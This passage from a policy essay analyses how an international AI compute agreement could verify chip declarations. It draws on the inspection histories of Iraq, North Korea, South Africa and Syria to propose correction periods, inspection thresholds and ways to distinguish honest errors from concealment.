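In June, inspectors photographed lorries carrying uranium-enrichment equipment away from a site while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. On 7 July, Iraq admitted to enriching uranium but said the work was peaceful. In September, inspectors found documents about bomb design in Baghdad, and Iraqi officials kept the inspectors in a car park for four days to stop them from leaving with the papers.

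The biological programme stayed hidden longer. UN inspectors uncovered it partly through a material balance. In 1988, Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, a nutrient for bacteria, and inspectors could account for only 22. Iraq said the imports were for hospitals, but its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. In July 1995, Iraq admitted to making biological agents, and a month later, after a senior official had defected, it admitted to putting them in weapons.

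But Iraq had secretly destroyed most of its undeclared weapons in 1991 without keeping reliable records, so it could not prove they were gone, and inspectors remained suspicious. The United States and its allies invaded in 2003, partly on the grounds that Iraq still had the weapons, and American investigators later concluded that it did not. A state that secretly scrapped its undeclared chips could also find itself unable to prove they were gone. An agreement should require states to keep such chips and declare them, even when destroying them seems safer.

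### A procedure for correcting the register

Honest states will also make mistakes in their first registers, like the American missile in the museum, and they need a way to correct them without being accused of cheating. The correction period could reasonably end with the first 90-day update under the MIRI draft. Until then, a state could add missing chips without penalty if it did so before anyone asked about them. Most of Syria's amendments would not have met that condition.

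The pardon should cover only the omission. In 90 days, 10,000 undeclared H100s could complete 77 training runs at the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, so a state that added such a cluster should also have to hand over the cluster's usage logs. The added chips would count towards the state's limit but would not raise any quota. States could still make corrections after the 90 days, but would have to explain them. Private owners would need their own amnesty, since a state's correction may expose them to prosecution.

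After the correction period, the other parties would put their doubts in writing. Each query should concern a particular gap, such as 400 chips that a seller shipped and nobody declared, and should stay on a numbered list until the parties agree it is closed. Nineteen questions on the OPCW's list for Syria remained open through a change of government. But the 90-day deadline set in 2020 came about six years after the OPCW began the list, and Syria lost its vote six months after missing that deadline. In an AI agreement, each query should have its own deadline from the start.

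The state should have to preserve the evidence as soon as it receives a query. That means leaving the chips where they are and keeping invoices, electricity bills and usage logs. North Korea's handling of its fuel rods shows how much evidence a state can destroy while diplomats are negotiating access. Inspectors would also need to question technicians and buyers without a government official in the room, since the records may be false.

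Suppose the parties allow 10 days for a written answer, 10 for records and interviews and 10 to arrange an inspection. That is too slow if the missing chips could finish a forbidden run in the meantime. The largest gap that the parties can safely leave to this procedure is:

number of chips = training limit ÷ (useful speed of each chip × length of the procedure)

At the speed the MIRI draft assumes for H100s, about 390 chips could reach a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 days, and about 39,000 could reach a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. A gap in the declaration larger than the number of chips for the applicable limit should trigger an inspection at once, while the written questions continue.

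With the lower limit, ordinary errors could set off inspections constantly. If a state declares 5 million chips and 0.1% of its entries are wrong, it has 5,000 errors, more than twelve times the trigger of 390. The solution is to apply that trigger to each site or owner, and a higher one to the whole country. Spread over 500 sites, 5,000 errors average ten per site. The national trigger would still be necessary, because a state could take ten chips from each of 500 sites and assemble them somewhere else.

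Someone then has to decide whether a gap in a declaration is a breach. Inspectors can establish the facts, for instance that 2,000 working H100s are in a building that the register does not list, but penalties are political and governments will want to decide them. If the United States and China both had to agree, as they would for a lasting change to the cluster minimum in the MIRI draft, either could block a ruling against itself. A workable compromise might be to let the technical staff order inspections and a temporary shutdown on their own authority. A council of governments could stop them only by a large majority, as with challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the council could not agree on a penalty, the other parties could suspend some of their own obligations.

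Having technical staff establish the facts would not end the arguments. Russia told the Security Council in September 2026 that OPCW officials had spent more than ten years politicising the Syrian case and dragging it out, according to the United Nations transcript.

### Telling error from concealment

The size of a gap in a declaration is the easiest thing to measure, and the parties can use it to judge how urgent the matter is, but it is poor evidence of intent. A government that overlooks a rented data centre may leave out 20,000 chips by accident, while one that is cheating carefully may hide only 500.

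The pattern of errors in a declaration can help inspectors judge whether chips were left out deliberately. Clerical errors should affect all types of chip and all owners, and some should make the state look worse, for example by listing chips twice. If the newest chips make up 5% of a state's register but 60% of its missing chips, somebody probably chose to leave them out. Inspectors should also compare the errors with those of other states, because some honest errors are lopsided too. For example, owners in any state are more likely to forget a chip than to list one that doesn't exist.

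An explanation counts for more if inspectors can check it against evidence that could prove it false. Hospital records contradicted Iraq's story about hospitals, and americium measurements contradicted North Korea's claim that it had extracted plutonium only once. If an operator says it returned 400 faulty chips to the maker, the maker should have a record of 400 matching serial numbers. Explanations that change after each discovery are a bad sign, as both Iraq and Syria showed.

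Cooperation is also good evidence, but inspectors can misread it. South Africa opened its records and turned out to have declared its material correctly. The new Syrian government has been just as open but has not been able to resolve all the outstanding questions about its declaration. Iraq obstructed inspectors for years after it had destroyed its stocks. Obstruction justifies more inspections and perhaps a separate penalty, but it does not prove that the missing items exist.

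Inspectors have to weigh evidence of this kind against how common honest mistakes are. Suppose 19 out of 20 unlisted clusters have turned out to be errors. Inspectors then find one leased under a false company name, which they judge 50 times more likely in a case of concealment than in a case of error. The odds of concealment rise from 1:19 to 50:19, a probability of about 72%. That is ample reason to shut the cluster down and search its records, though most governments would want more evidence before imposing sanctions.

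### Response time and training time

The gaps in Syria's declaration remained unresolved for more than twelve years before inspectors found the bombs. The table below compares the four cases with what 10,000 hidden H100s, running continuously, could have done in the same time.

| Case | Period | Days | Runs of 10²⁴ FLOP | Runs of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | First declaration to admission of enrichment, 1991 | 80 | 68 | 0 |
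| North Korea | Initial report to finding of breach, 1992–93 | 332 | 284 | 2 |
| South Africa | Initial report to IAEA's conclusion, 1991–93 | about 680 | about 580 | 5 |
| Syria | First declaration to discovery of munitions, 2013–26 | about 4,580 | about 3,900 | 39 |

Even the fastest of these would be far too slow for an agreement with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention would also be far too slow, because five days can pass before inspectors enter a site, which is enough time for four runs.

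Some of the delay is avoidable. Within months, IAEA inspectors saw that North Korea's figures were wrong, and within about a year the OPCW had doubts about Syria's. Refusals, negotiations and votes took up most of the remaining time. Automatic deadlines and the power to order a shutdown could reduce that time to days.

There would still be a delay before anyone noticed the gap in the declaration. A hidden cluster can start training the day its operators switch it on, and with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, it would probably finish its first forbidden model before the first query arrived. Late discovery is also less useful for AI than for chemical weapons. Once workers had destroyed the 42 Syrian bombs in front of inspectors, nobody could use them. Shutting down a cluster prevents further training, but the state can keep a copy of the weights from earlier runs.

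The procedure therefore has to deal with the model as well as the chips. A state caught with an undeclared cluster should have to hand over its training logs and show inspectors every model it trained there, though it could still hide one. With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, an agreement would have to depend mainly on deterring states from building the cluster. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would give inspectors almost four months to find a cluster of 10,000 H100s before it finished a run of that size.

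### When a small hidden share matters

One reply to this worry is that a small hidden cluster would not matter much because it could never keep pace with declared developers. Suppose the leading declared developer has 1 million H100e and the hidden cluster has 10,000. The hidden cluster would need a year to do what the leader can do in less than four days. If the leader's capacity doubled every nine months while the hidden cluster stayed the same size, its capacity would fall from 1% of the leader's to about 0.06% in three years. A state that wanted to overtake its rivals would gain little from cheating on this scale.

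This is a good argument for an agreement that lets declared AI development continue under supervision. It also suggests that the parties to such an agreement could tolerate some gaps in the baseline and focus on those large enough to affect the balance between them.

The reply fails if the agreement stops development, because the hidden cluster then has a fixed target. Suppose training the best model before the halt took 90 days on 1 million H100s, or about 7.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would need almost 25 years to do that much computation. But if the computation needed for a given level of ability kept falling by a factor of three each year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, a state could wait three years and then train an equally capable model in eleven months, catching up in about four years. The MIRI draft's research ban might slow this progress,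 though a state hiding a cluster could also hide researchers.

Deep cuts also weaken the reply. If the leading developer had to reduce its capacity from 1 million H100e to 50,000, the hidden 10,000 would go from 1% of that capacity to 20%.

Keeping pace also doesn't matter if the danger comes from a model reaching a certain level of ability, such as being able to help design a biological weapon, because that model would be dangerous even if others had better ones. The state may not have to train such a model from scratch. If it had stolen the weights of a leading model, 10,000 H100s could give that model another 10²³ FLOP of training in less than three hours. That is the most additional training the MIRI draft allows for an existing model.
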